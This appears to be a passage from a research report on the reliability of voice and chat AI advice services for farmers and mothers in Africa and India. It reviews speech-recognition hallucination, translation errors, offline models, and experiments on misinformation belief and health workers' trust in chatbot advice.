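In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) played 42 recordings of an empty room to Whisper large-v3, which wrote words for 61.9% of them. The figure for music was 97%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the same model produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. These rates depend heavily on the sounds chosen and on whether a stray full stop counts as text. Zolkepli also ran the model without the software that many services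 use to remove silence before transcription.

Invented text is much rarer when someone is speaking. In a 2024 study summarized by Zolkepli, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The rate was higher for speakers who paused for longer. Whisper might also invent text when a farmer stops to think or leaves the line open beside a running pump, although the study did not test such calls.

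Training a model to write nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper adapted for Malay wrote words for only 16.7% of the empty-room recordings, but it recovered 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for Whisper large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by training Whisper on recordings with no speech and recordings of a voice saying the phrases it tends to invent. This version wrote words for 2.4% of the empty-room recordings and recovered 83% of spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for nearly half of a harder set of real recordings without voices.

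### Translation, and what happened with Gikuyu

A good transcript is of little use if the next program can't process it. Digital Green and two partners, Karya and Gooey.ai, collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers to build speech recognition for Gikuyu. They checked 76 hours and used the data to train an existing model from Meta. According to Collis and colleagues, the result was the best Gikuyu speech recognition available at the time.

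The team then connected the speech recognition software to translation software and had a language model rate how much of the meaning survived, from 0 for nonsense to 1 for a perfect translation. The combined system did much worse than the speech recognition had done alone. Collis and colleagues suspect the cause was the marks that Gikuyu writers put over *i* and *u*. Different programs use different marks, and Gikuyu has no standard spelling. A native speaker can tell what the writer meant, but the translation programs gave very different results depending on the mark. Programs that do well in separate tests could therefore still fail when combined.

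Translation also tends to be worse from English into the farmer's language than in the other direction. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several GPT, Gemini and Claude models on written sentences related to the COVID-19 pandemic. It scored each translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The best scores for Swahili were 68 into English and 62 out of it. For Amharic, the main language of the Ethiopian government, they were 61 and 36. Scores for texts in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but nearly all the languages scored lower out of English than into it.

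Bansal and colleagues called a translation usable if it reached a minimum score on two such measures. This standard is rough, and they checked it with human readers for only a few languages. Hindi passed in both directions. About half of the African languages passed when translated into English, but only Swahili, Lingala and Arabic passed in both directions. A service in one of the other languages might therefore translate a mother's question adequately but garble the instructions it gives her.

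Performance can also change even if the operator changes nothing. Google's score for translating Somali into English was 58 in 2023, 37 in 2025 and 59 in 2026. A service that tested its translations once, before launch, would have missed the drop.

### How small error rates add up

Even fairly reliable steps can make an unreliable service. Suppose that speech recognition preserves the meaning of 90% of questions, translation into English 95%, and translation back 90%. Suppose also that the model answers 90% of questions correctly, and that callers can understand 98% of the spoken replies. These numbers are purely illustrative. If failures at different steps are unrelated, the share of callers who get a correct answer is:

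0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.68

Nearly a third of callers would get a wrong or garbled answer, although no step fails more than one time in ten.

In practice, failures are often related. The share of callers who get a correct answer could be as high as 90% if all the failures happened on the same calls, perhaps those from a noisy market, or as low as 63% if no two ever happened on the same call. A capable model can also repair some mistakes, for example by working out that a question about when to sow a "village" is probably about wheat. In the Gikuyu case, however, accuracy may be lower than estimated, because a translation program that preserves 95% of the meaning in clean text may preserve far less in the text that speech recognition produces. An operator can only find the true figure by testing the whole service with recorded questions from its own callers.

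### Questions that leave out important details

Even a perfect transcript will lack relevant details that the caller did not mention. The Embu farmer did not say which variety of bean she grows or whether she can irrigate, and either might change the answer.

Health questions often leave out details needed to answer them. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal health assistant for a WhatsApp service in India, evaluated on 781 real questions. Many questions sent to the service were short and vague and mixed two languages, and users sometimes left out symptoms or how far along the pregnancy was. Indian community organizations interviewed for *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) wanted chatbots to ask for missing details, because users often leave them out of their first question. *SIM-UT* (2026), a set of simulated users for testing medical chatbots, includes a patient who describes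 their medicines only vaguely. This evidence does not show how often a missing detail leads to harmful advice.

Exam scores may overstate how well a chatbot will do with the public. The medical exam on which GPT-5 did well in English gave the model the details it needed and a list of possible answers. A worried parent may say only that the baby is hot and leave out the baby's age, which can determine whether a fever is an emergency.

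The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to ask a follow-up question. Collis and colleagues list this among the abilities that models for farm advice still need to improve. On a phone line, each follow-up question also adds a wait and another round of speech recognition and translation, which can introduce new errors, so an operator may be tempted to let the model guess instead.

### Delay and short replies

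All five services in Kenya and Bihar struggled to keep the wait for a spoken answer consistently below five seconds. One cut its average delay by a factor of 25, to just under ten seconds, by running its models on computers in the same country and sending smaller audio files. That implies an earlier average of about four minutes. Several services also used software to cut silence from recordings before transcription. This saves time and data, and it should leave speech recognition with fewer silent stretches to fill with invented words.

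Delay probably affects accuracy as well as convenience. A caller who hears nothing for ten seconds may hang up, or start talking again and garble the recording. Delay also gives operators a reason to choose a smaller, faster model or to skip a second check of the answer.

Telephone answers have to be short because a caller can't skim them or scroll back. A written answer about a pesticide might give the dose, the protective clothing to wear, the number of days to wait before harvest and a warning to keep away from streams. A 20-second spoken version might keep only the dose. Even if the dose is correct, a farmer who doesn't hear the rest could poison herself or sell unsafe vegetables.

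The closest evidence on omitted guidance comes from written answers. In *Offline-First Quantized AI*, Okenla, John and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 150 answers from a maternal health assistant that HelpMum, a Nigerian organization, is developing. The answers averaged 3.8 out of 4, but completeness scored lowest of the five qualities rated. This was mostly because one strict reviewer gave an average of 2.6 for completeness, while the other two gave almost 4. The reviewers may have disagreed about how much a short answer needs to include.

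In a separate part of the study, the model answered a question about itching at night, which can be a sign of a liver disorder in pregnancy. Its advice was otherwise reasonable, but a few changed words removed the urgency. The passage it had been given called for contacting a clinic promptly, while the model said to mention the itching at the next visit.

### Models that run without a connection

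A model stored on the phone works without a signal and avoids the cost and delay of sending data. But it has to be small enough to fit on the phone, and small models are less accurate overall and their accuracy drops more in African languages, as the medical exam discussed earlier showed.

Okenla and colleagues compared two small models for HelpMum's assistant, Google's Gemma 4 E2B and Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B. In 45 simulated conversations, a language model rated how well each small model used facts mentioned earlier. Gemma averaged 3.9 out of 4 and Qwen 2.2. A woman who says at the start that she is seven months pregnant might therefore get advice from Qwen that ignores her pregnancy. The team chose Gemma, although Qwen was about twice as fast in conversation and used less than half the memory.

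Gemma worked offline on a Samsung phone with 6 gigabytes of memory. The median answer took 14.3 seconds, with the first words appearing after 8.6 seconds, but these figures come from only nine requests. On a simulated phone with 4 gigabytes, Android shut Gemma down before it could start. Qwen started but had not finished its first answer using retrieved documents after ten minutes. People with the worst connections often have the cheapest phones, which may leave many of those who most need an offline assistant unable to run a good one.

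*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a similar assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, where connections are intermittent. It searches 87 medical guidelines stored on the phone and answers with citations, using a larger version of Gemma 4. Answers take tens of seconds on a current Android phone and longer on cheaper ones. The system is a research prototype for trained staff, who could recognize some mistakes. HelpMum's assistant is meant for pregnant women and caregivers as well as health workers, but its evaluation used prepared questions and involved no patients.

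Both studies concentrate on written answers. A person who cannot read would also need speech recognition and a synthetic voice on the phone, which would use more memory and bring back some of the errors described above. Offline models also can't look up today's weather or market prices. An offline model could give the Embu farmer a general planting calendar, but she was calling because the rains had not followed it.

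### Models that work directly with speech

Some newer models accept and produce speech without a separate program for each step. Collis and colleagues mention GPT-4o and Gemini's live audio service, and note that the strongest models can already combine translation and reasoning in languages such as Swahili and Hindi. In the illustrative calculation, removing both translation steps would raise the share of correct answers from 68% to 79%, if nothing else got worse. It might also prevent errors like the one with paddy, where one program misread another's spelling.

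There is still little evidence for these gains. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can process sound directly, preserved Hindi farming terms better than any other system in Digital Green's test. But the researchers used it to write transcripts, so the test does not show whether it would give better advice straight from a recording. Gemini also got about 38% of words wrong in both Telugu and Odia, so processing sound directly does not make up for too little training in a language. Collis and colleagues cite 2025 research in which models reasoned better about complex questions in text than in speech.

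Separate steps also make mistakes easier to trace. When a mushroom grower complains about a strange answer, staff can open the transcript, find the word "mosquitoes" and add a correction for the next caller. A model that converts speech directly to speech may leave only two recordings, and someone who speaks the language would have to listen to both. The operator could also ask the model for a transcript, but this might contain "mushrooms" even when the answer was about mosquitoes.

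## What experiments show about susceptibility to misinformation

Whether a chatbot's wrong answer harms the person who hears it depends on whether they believe it. Many experiments have tested who believes false claims, and they give only partial support to the common assumption that people with little schooling or digital experience believe them more readily. Nearly all of these experiments used news headlines and forwarded messages rather than chatbot answers. In a large Indian comparison, a rural group with little schooling believed more false headlines than a highly educated group, but it also believed more true ones. Among people who are already online, schooling makes little difference.

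### Believing false claims and believing every claim

*Discernment* is the share of true claims a person accepts minus the share of false claims the person accepts. Suppose three women each hear ten true and ten false claims about health:

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 30 points |
| Kamla | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 30 points |
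| Rita | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 points |

Meena and Kamla are equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but Kamla is harder to persuade. She rejects four out of ten true claims, and one of them might be that bleeding in pregnancy needs a doctor. If a survey asked only about false claims, Kamla would look like the wisest of the three, and Meena and Rita would look equally gullible.

The distinction also matters for judging remedies. A campaign against false news might make Meena as doubtful as Kamla. Her false beliefs would fall by half, so the campaign would seem to have worked, but she would be no better at telling true news from false. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which participants spotted more false news after an intervention only because they had become more inclined to call any news false.

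### A rural and a highly educated group in India

*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) surveyed two groups of Hindi speakers during India's 2019 general election. One group was 3,273 people recruited online, through a website for paid tasks and survey panels. A polling firm interviewed the other group, 3,744 people chosen at random from the voter rolls in a largely rural part of the state of Uttar Pradesh. Everyone judged six true and six false headlines. The online group read them on a screen, while interviewers read them aloud to the rural group because literacy there was low.

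| | Online group | Rural group |
|---|---|---|
| University graduates | 76% | 6% |
| WhatsApp users | 90% | 11% |
| Median age | 30 | 37 |
| True headlines accepted | 63% | 72% |
| False headlines accepted | 49% | 62% |
| Discernment | 14 points | 10 points |

The rural group accepted 13 percentage points more of the false headlines and 9 points more of the true ones, so the gap in discernment, the ability to tell true headlines from false, was only 4 points. Most of the group's extra belief in false headlines went along with a greater readiness to believe any headline.

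Even those 4 points may have little to do with schooling. The groups also differed in age, caste and interest in politics, and the researchers chose the rural constituencies partly for their religious tensions, which they expected to increase belief in rumors. Some people may also find it awkward to tell a visiting interviewer that a headline she has just read out is false, which would raise acceptance of both true and false headlines.

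### Schooling in larger studies

The rural group's readiness to believe is unusual. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), covered 194,438 participants in 40 countries. The participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, but they typically erred a little towards doubt, as they were slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news.

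To find which traits go with good judgment, Sultan and colleagues pooled the individual answers of 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments. Participants judged about 68% of headlines correctly. Education had no clear effect on discernment, with an estimate of 0.07 and a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.13. On the same scale, the estimate for analytical thinking, measured with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, was 0.66. More educated people were also slightly more inclined to believe headlines in general, the reverse of the Indian pattern. Older people showed better discernment than younger people, although they tend to have weaker digital skills.

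Outside the United States, education seems to help a little. In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023) had about 8,500 social media users, in countries that included India, Nigeria, Egypt and the Philippines, rate the accuracy of ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. Participants with college degrees were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but the link was less than half as strong as for analytical thinking. People in less urban areas did worse. So did people who rated their own social status higher, which doesn't fit the idea that poor people are the easiest to fool. People who generally trusted others did no worse than people who didn't.

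The differences between countries were larger. Indian participants believed the false headlines more than twice as much as British participants did, while belief in the true headlines varied little from country to country. India had the lowest discernment of the 16 countries, and Nigeria was also near the bottom. But national income predicts discernment poorly, since Brazil and South Africa both ranked above the United States. A lack of internet experience can't explain India's result either, because every participant used social media.

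Most of these links between personal traits and discernment are exploratory, because Arechar and colleagues had committed in advance to examining only the thinking puzzles. Le Foll, Leung and colleagues (2025) later reran the analysis for an Institute for Replication discussion paper and got closely matching results, though they found it hard to compare the article with its original plan.

### Who is missing from the samples

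A study in which nearly everyone finished secondary school can't show how susceptible someone with three years of schooling would be to misinformation. Sultan and colleagues compared Americans with secondary, undergraduate and graduate education, all of whom could read the headlines and use a paid-survey website. Arechar and colleagues note that their participants were better educated than the general population in some countries. Their finding that education matters little therefore applies to differences among fairly well-educated people.

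How researchers recruit participants can matter more than the traits they study. In the American data, people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, had much better discernment than those recruited through Lucid, a survey marketplace. The estimated difference was 0.60, more than eight times the estimate for education. If two online sources differ this much within one country, results from either may be very inaccurate for villagers who are rarely online.

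Door-to-door research can miss people without reliable internet access. Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested a training session with 1,224 people in Gaya, a city in Bihar. Participants needed their own smartphone, six months of working internet and WhatsApp. Only 20% of the households that interviewers tried had someone who qualified, according to the study's online appendices. The sample was 91% male with a median age of 24, partly because many women used their husbands' phones.

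Within this group, schooling helped slightly. Participants judged 14 political stories, and the most educated got about half a story more right than the least educated, after controlling for other traits. People who rated their own understanding of WhatsApp highest got about 1.3 fewer right than those who rated it lowest. Badrinathan uses this rating to measure digital literacy, but people may overrate themselves, and knowing how an app works is different from being able to judge the stories received through it. Twelve of the 14 stories were false, so participants could score well by doubting most stories.

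Participants in Gaya rejected about four-fifths of the false stories, a much higher share than either group in the Uttar Pradesh study. This doesn't show that they were better judges, because the stories were different (one was that cow urine cures cancer) and the interviewers had told participants that some were false. The share of false claims that people believe depends heavily on which claims researchers choose, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

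Ali and Qazi (2022) surveyed 621 people by telephone because people with little digital literacy may be under-represented in online panels. The participants were chosen at random from low- and middle-income areas of Lahore, Pakistan, but this sample too included only social media users. The rural sample in Uttar Pradesh is the closest of all these to the people who might call a farm advice line on a basic phone.

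### Teaching people to spot false claims

Teaching digital skills should help if poor skills are the main reason people believe false claims. Guess and colleagues gave some participants in both Indian groups six tips adapted from Facebook and WhatsApp. In the online group, acceptance of false headlines fell from 49% to 44% and acceptance of true ones from 63% to 60%, so discernment, the gap between the two, rose by about 2 points. The gain was no longer measurable in a second survey weeks later.

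The tips had no detectable effect on the rural group. Guess and colleagues suggest that people who rarely see news online had trouble applying them. Even in the highly educated online group, only 28% correctly answered all the questions about what the tips said. The tips clearly reduced belief in false headlines less in the rural group than in the online group, but the difference in their effect on discernment between the two groups could have been due to chance.

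Ali and Qazi (2021), in *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions*, ran a randomized trial in Pakistan with city dwellers who had low digital literacy. A video with general advice about misinformation had no significant effect. Adding feedback on how each person had dealt with false news in the past improved their ability to identify it by 0.14 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 56th percentile. Participants also became slightly worse at recognizing true news, mainly because of the women's answers. That decline could have been due to chance, but some of the gain may have come from people becoming more doubtful of news in general.

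Badrinathan's training in Gaya took about an hour per household. Interviewers taught two ways to verify information and handed out a flyer with tips and corrections of four false political stories. When they returned about two weeks later, trained and untrained participants did equally well on the 14 stories. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an average gain of 0.2 stories or more.

A much longer program in the same state succeeded. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, run with a state agency, that covered 583 villages and more than 13,500 students aged 13 to 18. Students in the program took a four-month classroom course on health misinformation. They became better at telling true health claims from false ones and relied more on scientific sources. The gains remained four months later and carried over to political claims,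 which the course had not covered. The students' parents also improved, presumably because the students talked about the lessons at home.

This trial is the strongest evidence that people in poor rural areas can learn discernment, and they didn't need to be online to learn it. Only 19% of the students reported using the internet, according to *Can Media Literacy Help Battle Misinformation*, an article one of the researchers wrote for The Wire. But the program differed from the session in Gaya in several ways. It lasted months, an authority figure taught students alongside their classmates, and the subject was health instead of an election. Comparing the two trials can't show which of these explains their different results. A school course also doesn't directly reach adults who left school long ago, a problem Schoenberger raises in an article about the trial.

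Democratic Erosion's review *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024) examined nine randomized trials in lower-income countries and concluded that media literacy training works in some cases but not all. Another review, *Towards the study of world misinformation* (2025), also describes the results of this research as mixed.

### Political loyalty and prior beliefs

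The average result in Gaya combines two opposite effects. Six of the false stories favored the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India. The training increased the number of these six stories that people identified as false by about 0.25 among those who did not support the party, and reduced it by about 0.13 among BJP supporters. The flyers had corrected false stories, and Badrinathan argues that supporters responded by defending their party. Researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, in which people accept what suits them and look for faults in what does not.

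Political loyalty mostly affects which claims people believe and has little effect on how well they tell true from false. Sultan and colleagues found that Americans of both parties were more likely to accept headlines that suited their politics, whether true or false. This tendency was slightly stronger among people who did well on the thinking puzzles. Education and reasoning skill therefore don't reliably protect people from believing false claims they want to be true. However, Guess and colleagues found no consistent sign that their tips worked worse on headlines people wanted to believe, so training doesn't always provoke the resistance that Badrinathan saw.

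Few questions about crops or fevers involve party loyalty, but beliefs about health can have a similar effect. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, a 2026 study, found that pseudoscientific beliefs were the most important influence on how well people told true health claims from false ones, though the effect was modest. It cites earlier research on COVID-19 vaccines in which a tendency to favor anti-vaccine claims predicted belief in misinformation better than discernment did. The first surveys in Bihar's schools found a strong attachment to folk remedies. A mother who already trusts a herbal cure may accept a chatbot's wrong answer that recommends it and reject a correct one that doesn't, however much schooling she has.

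Having heard a claim before also makes it more believable. In six of the American experiments, participants said whether each headline was familiar, and they were much more likely to accept the familiar ones, whether true or false. A village rumor gains credibility this way as it spreads. If a chatbot repeats the rumor, perhaps because it also appeared in the training text, the caller may take this as confirmation from a second source.

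### Trusted senders and repeated fact-checks

People also judge a claim by who sends it. According to *truth-default theory*, summarized in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults*, people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. In experiments, participants who were made suspicious of a sender became better at detecting false messages but worse at recognizing true ones. Trusting a sender can therefore help or harm people, depending on how often the sender is right.

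Shahid (2025) notes in *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* that communities in Pakistan, where many people have limited literacy, rely on informal networks for information. A relative or neighbor may be easier to question than a website but no better informed.

A trial in Zimbabwe used people's trust in a newsletter to spread correct information about COVID-19. *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) studied messages that the newsletter sent to its roughly 27,000 subscribers. In a survey of 864 people, the messages raised knowledge about the disease by 0.26 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points according to *Countering Covid-19 Misinformation through WhatsApp in Zimbabwe*, a summary by the research center J-PAL.

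The trial also measured behavior, which few of these studies do. People may not admit to breaking a lockdown, so it used a *list experiment*. Participants reported how many activities on a list they had done, without revealing which ones. Some lists included breaking the lockdown and others didn't, and the difference between the average counts estimates the share of people who broke it. By this measure, the messages reduced lockdown breaking by 30 percentage points. This seems a very large effect for a small gain in knowledge, and list experiments give imprecise estimates, so the true effect may be much smaller. The participants had also chosen to subscribe to the newsletter, and the trial had no comparison message from a source they distrusted, so it can't show how much of the effect came from trust.

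Bowles and colleagues later worked on a longer trial in South Africa with two other researchers and Africa Check, a fact-checking organization. The trial involved 8,947 adult Facebook users, according to J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*. Over six months, participants received three fact-checks every two weeks as text messages or podcasts. The Duke Center for International Development reports that they became better at identifying political and health misinformation that was new to them, especially if the researchers had paid them to follow the fact-checks.

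Short texts and podcasts with an empathetic tone worked best, according to EGAP's *Mercury Project Spotlight*, an interview with the researchers. The podcasts are more promising for people who cannot read, although a sample of Facebook users probably includes few of them. Participants also became more doubtful of social media content and less willing to share it. The need to pay participants suggests that many people would ignore a free fact-checking service, even if it could help them.

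### From headlines to a private answer

A false answer from a chatbot could be harder to spot than a false headline. People often know something about a headline's subject and can reject a claim that clashes with it, but a farmer who asks a chatbot when to plant beans doesn't know the answer. Two cues that help people judge news are also missing. One tip in the trial by Guess and colleagues was to distrust shocking headlines, but a planting date three weeks too early isn't shocking. Sultan and colleagues found that people judged headlines better when they could see the source, but on a phone line, right and wrong answers come from the same source in the same voice.

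The experiments also ask people to rate accuracy, which prompts them to think about it. Arechar and colleagues found that people in all 16 countries were less discerning when deciding what to share than when judging accuracy, which suggests that they sometimes pass on claims they would recognize as false if asked. Farmers get no such prompt before acting on advice about when to plant, so headline studies may overestimate how critically people listen to advice in daily life.

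Other people can help correct a public claim. In almost every country that Arechar and colleagues studied, averaging the ratings of 15 ordinary people could separate a true headline from a false one more than 90% of the time. Fact-checkers can also debunk a rumor once for thousands of readers. Neither method works when only one person has heard the answer, as when she asks a chatbot about her own field or child.

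Private answers are less of a problem in some ways. Most people have no political side to defend when they ask about pesticide, so the resistance that Badrinathan found among party supporters may be rare. But hope could have a similar effect. For example, a parent who can't afford a trip to the clinic has a strong reason to believe that their child's fever will pass.

The mix of true and false claims is different too, and this changes the value of doubt. Most headline studies show equal numbers of each, while a good chatbot might be right nine times out of ten. Suppose Meena and Kamla, from the example above, each ask such a chatbot 100 questions and judge the answers as they judged the health claims:

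| | Correct answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Meena | 81 | 6 |
| Kamla | 54 | 3 |

Kamla avoids three wrong answers but loses 27 correct ones. Her caution is worth it only if the average wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as the average correct answer does good. That may be true of pesticide doses but probably isn't of most questions about planting. Teaching people to doubt chatbots in general could therefore leave them worse off, even if they believe fewer false answers.

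The headline research applies most directly to the neighbor who hears the answer from the farmer, because the neighbor, like a reader of headlines, did not ask for it. The neighbor may hear the same planting date from two other people, and each repetition makes it more familiar, even if all three got it from the same phone call.

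## Whether users notice wrong answers and can check them

A person can catch a chatbot's mistake by knowing the right answer or checking another source. An experienced nurse can reject a wrong vaccination date without a phone signal. A parent with no medical training needs a second source, which may cost money, take a day's travel or require reading. Experiments with health workers in India suggest that even people who know the right answer often follow a wrong one, and that the voice in which a chatbot gives advice can greatly affect whether they follow it.

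### Right and wrong advice in four voices

India's Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) are village women who visit families at home to advise them on pregnancy, vaccination and child health. They receive two to four weeks of training, according to Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026). Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested how well 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan could tell good advice from bad. The women had worked as ASHAs for an average of nearly 15 years, and 82% had no more than a high school education. None had used a chatbot built on a language model before the experiment in August 2024.

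The researchers wrote messages for four imaginary chatbots and showed them to the ASHAs as pictures of WhatsApp conversations. All four gave the same information in different voices. For example, the neutral chatbot said only that babies should get the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis at birth, or within the first year if they missed it. The majority chatbot added that 84% of ASHAs in the area did this. The friendly peer chatbot credited the advice to Radhika, an ASHA who worked nearby, and the health department chatbot cited official guidelines.

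Each ASHA first compared the chatbots in pairs and chose the one she liked better. The friendly peer chatbot won 53 of its 61 comparisons, while the health department chatbot won 11.

Each ASHA then read four more answers, some correct and some wrong, and said whether she would follow each one. Two of the questions had clear answers in her training, such as when to give a vaccine. The other two involved a conflict between the rules and village life. In one, a mother wants to give birth at a health facility but her family objects. ASHAs learn to keep counseling the family in this situation, so the wrong answer was to stop trying. Each woman saw two of the voices on the clear questions and the other two on the questions involving a conflict.

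The main measure was *calibrated trust*:

calibrated trust = share of correct answers followed − share of wrong answers followed

Someone who follows every correct answer and no wrong ones scores 100 points, while someone who follows every answer or none scores zero. The calculation resembles the one for discernment in the headline experiments, but uses what people say they would do instead of what they believe. The share of wrong answers followed measures *overreliance*.

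On the clear questions, the ASHAs followed 84.7% of correct answers and 58.7% of wrong ones, for a calibrated trust of 26 points. The results varied greatly by voice:

| Voice | Clear questions: correct answers followed | Clear questions: wrong answers followed | Calibrated trust | Contested questions: correct answers followed | Contested questions: wrong answers followed | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
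| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3 | 85.7% | 53.3% | 32.4 |
| Majority of ASHAs | 86.7% | 57.1% | 29.5 | 71.4% | 80.0% | −8.6 |
| Friendly peer | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0 | 93.8% | 100.0% | −6.2 |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81.4 | 88.9% | 7.1% | 81.8 |

When answers to the clear questions appeared to come from a friendly peer, the ASHAs followed 90% of the wrong ones and 75% of the correct ones. When the answers appeared to come from the health department, they followed 9.1% of the wrong ones and 90.5% of the correct ones. The questions came from the same small set, so the ASHAs probably knew enough to reject most of the wrong answers, but whether they used that knowledge seems to have depended on who appeared to be speaking.

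The friendly peer was the most popular personality and therefore also the most dangerous when it was wrong. An operator who chose a chatbot's personality based on what users liked would have picked it.

The overall figures give little support for Wadhwa and colleagues' conclusion that the contested questions weakened the ASHAs' ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. The share of wrong answers followed rose only from 58.7% to 61.7%, a difference chance could easily produce with about 60 wrong answers of each kind. Calibrated trust changed the most for the majority voice, falling from 29.5 points to −8.6.

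### Why the official voice did better

In interviews after the test, ASHAs said that the friendly peer felt like a colleague agreeing with them. One explained that when it confirmed something she did every day, she said yes without stopping to think. The health department's formal style made another ASHA slow down and compare the answer with the right one, which she already knew, and she saw the mistake.

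Some users noticed a conflict with what they knew but found an explanation for it. One wrong answer was that a child who missed the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. The ASHA who read it had never heard of this rule, but she thought the guidance might have changed since her training because the friendly peer had added that another ASHA from her health center gave the same advice.

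Wadhwa and colleagues don't regard this as foolish. ASHAs usually take their questions to each other first, and they can often learn more from an experienced colleague than from a manual about what a family will accept. But they place the same trust in a chatbot that imitates such a colleague, and only a real colleague has to face the other ASHAs if her advice turns out badly.

The wording of the wrong answers may explain part of the difference. In the case about a family that objected, the health department's wrong answer made a false claim about official guidelines, which a trained ASHA could check against what she had learned. The friendly peer's wrong answer was that an ASHA had stopped counseling a family that resisted. This could easily have happened, and an ASHA who had faced an angry family might agree to do the same even if she knew the rule.

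It would be risky to conclude that chatbots for the public should sound official. The formal voice helped ASHAs because it reminded them of their training. A mother without that training has nothing to compare the answer with. She might be more inclined to obey a wrong instruction presented as coming from the health department, though the experiment did not test this.

The percentages also come from small samples. The 90% is 18 of 20 wrong answers, and the 9.1% is one of 11. The gap between those two is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences in the table could easily be. For example, the friendly peer's calibrated trust was not clearly lower than the neutral voice's (p = 0.095), while the health department's was probably higher (p = 0.04).

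The pictures could not show a real conversation, in which an ASHA might ask a follow-up question or learn from earlier mistakes. About half the answers were wrong, probably far more than a good chatbot would get wrong on such basic questions. Users who rarely see errors may be less watchful than the ASHAs were. But an ASHA with a real patient might be more careful than one answering a researcher.

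### Health workers who thought a machine could not be wrong

Two earlier studies help explain why trained workers might accept a wrong answer. *It cannot do all of my work* (Okolo, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) reports telephone interviews with 21 ASHAs in Uttar Pradesh in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. The women first watched a video about a fictional app that diagnosed a baby's pneumonia through a phone camera. The video mentioned that the app sometimes made mistakes.

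Even so, 17 of the 21 said they would trust it, and six would believe it over their own diagnosis. Fifteen expected to recognize its wrong answers from their training and experience. Only one considered that she might fail to notice them. The Rajasthan results suggest that this confidence was too high, although the two studies involved different women and technology.

Twelve of the 21 said they would rerun the app if they doubted a result, and Okolo and colleagues describe workers who would repeat the test until it matched what they believed. That helps only if the worker is already right. If a baby has pneumonia but she thinks it has a cold, she will rerun the app until it gives the wrong diagnosis.

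In the second study, *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), 35 health workers in Uttar Pradesh tried a mock-up themselves, photographing a yellow-colored baby doll with an app that appeared to detect jaundice. Many compared the app to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong". When the app's output contradicted their expectations, workers began to doubt their own understanding of jaundice.

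The app also displayed pictures meant to explain its diagnosis by highlighting parts of the baby's body. Most of the workers couldn't understand them, and some thought only the highlighted parts had jaundice. The pictures still increased their trust in the app. An explanation can evidently make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who can't evaluate it, and a chatbot might do the same by citing a medical guideline the user can't read.

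Past accuracy is a weaker guide for a chatbot than for a thermometer. A thermometer that worked this morning will probably work this afternoon, but a chatbot can give the correct vaccination schedule and then invent a clinic's phone number a minute later. Someone who has only used devices that do one job could reasonably expect the two to be equally consistent. *ASHABot* (2024), about a language-model chatbot for community health workers, also warns that these workers tend to rely heavily on AI tools they don't know well.

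These studies concern health workers, so they provide little evidence of how well farmers or patients spot errors. Farmers may do better on some subjects. A woman who has grown beans for 30 years would probably notice a planting date in the wrong season, but she might not know the correct dose of a pesticide that reached the local shop last month.

### What it takes to check an answer

Suppose a farmer hears a pesticide dose on a telephone advice line and wants to check it. To look it up online, she needs a phone that can open web pages, a connection and money for data. She also has to spell the product's name, find a page in a language she reads and judge whether it is reliable. The label on the bottle is a better source and needs no connection, but she has to be able to read it and work out the right amount for her sprayer.

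A link to the source would save the caller from searching for it, but a link can't be sent through a phone call. The service could read out the document's name, which helps only if she can remember it and get a copy. It could text her the link, but many basic phones can't open it.

*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) notes that mobile operators in some African countries sell cheap plans that cover only social media. Someone with one of these plans could get a chatbot's answer on WhatsApp but have to buy more data to open a page it links to.

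The easiest way for users to check an answer is to ask the chatbot again. This may reveal a speech recognition mistake, because the software might recognize a word such as "beans" correctly the second time. Users also have reason for doubt if the answers differ, but a repeated answer may still be wrong, because a model that lacks a fact may produce the same error twice.

### Web search and a chatbot in Sierra Leone

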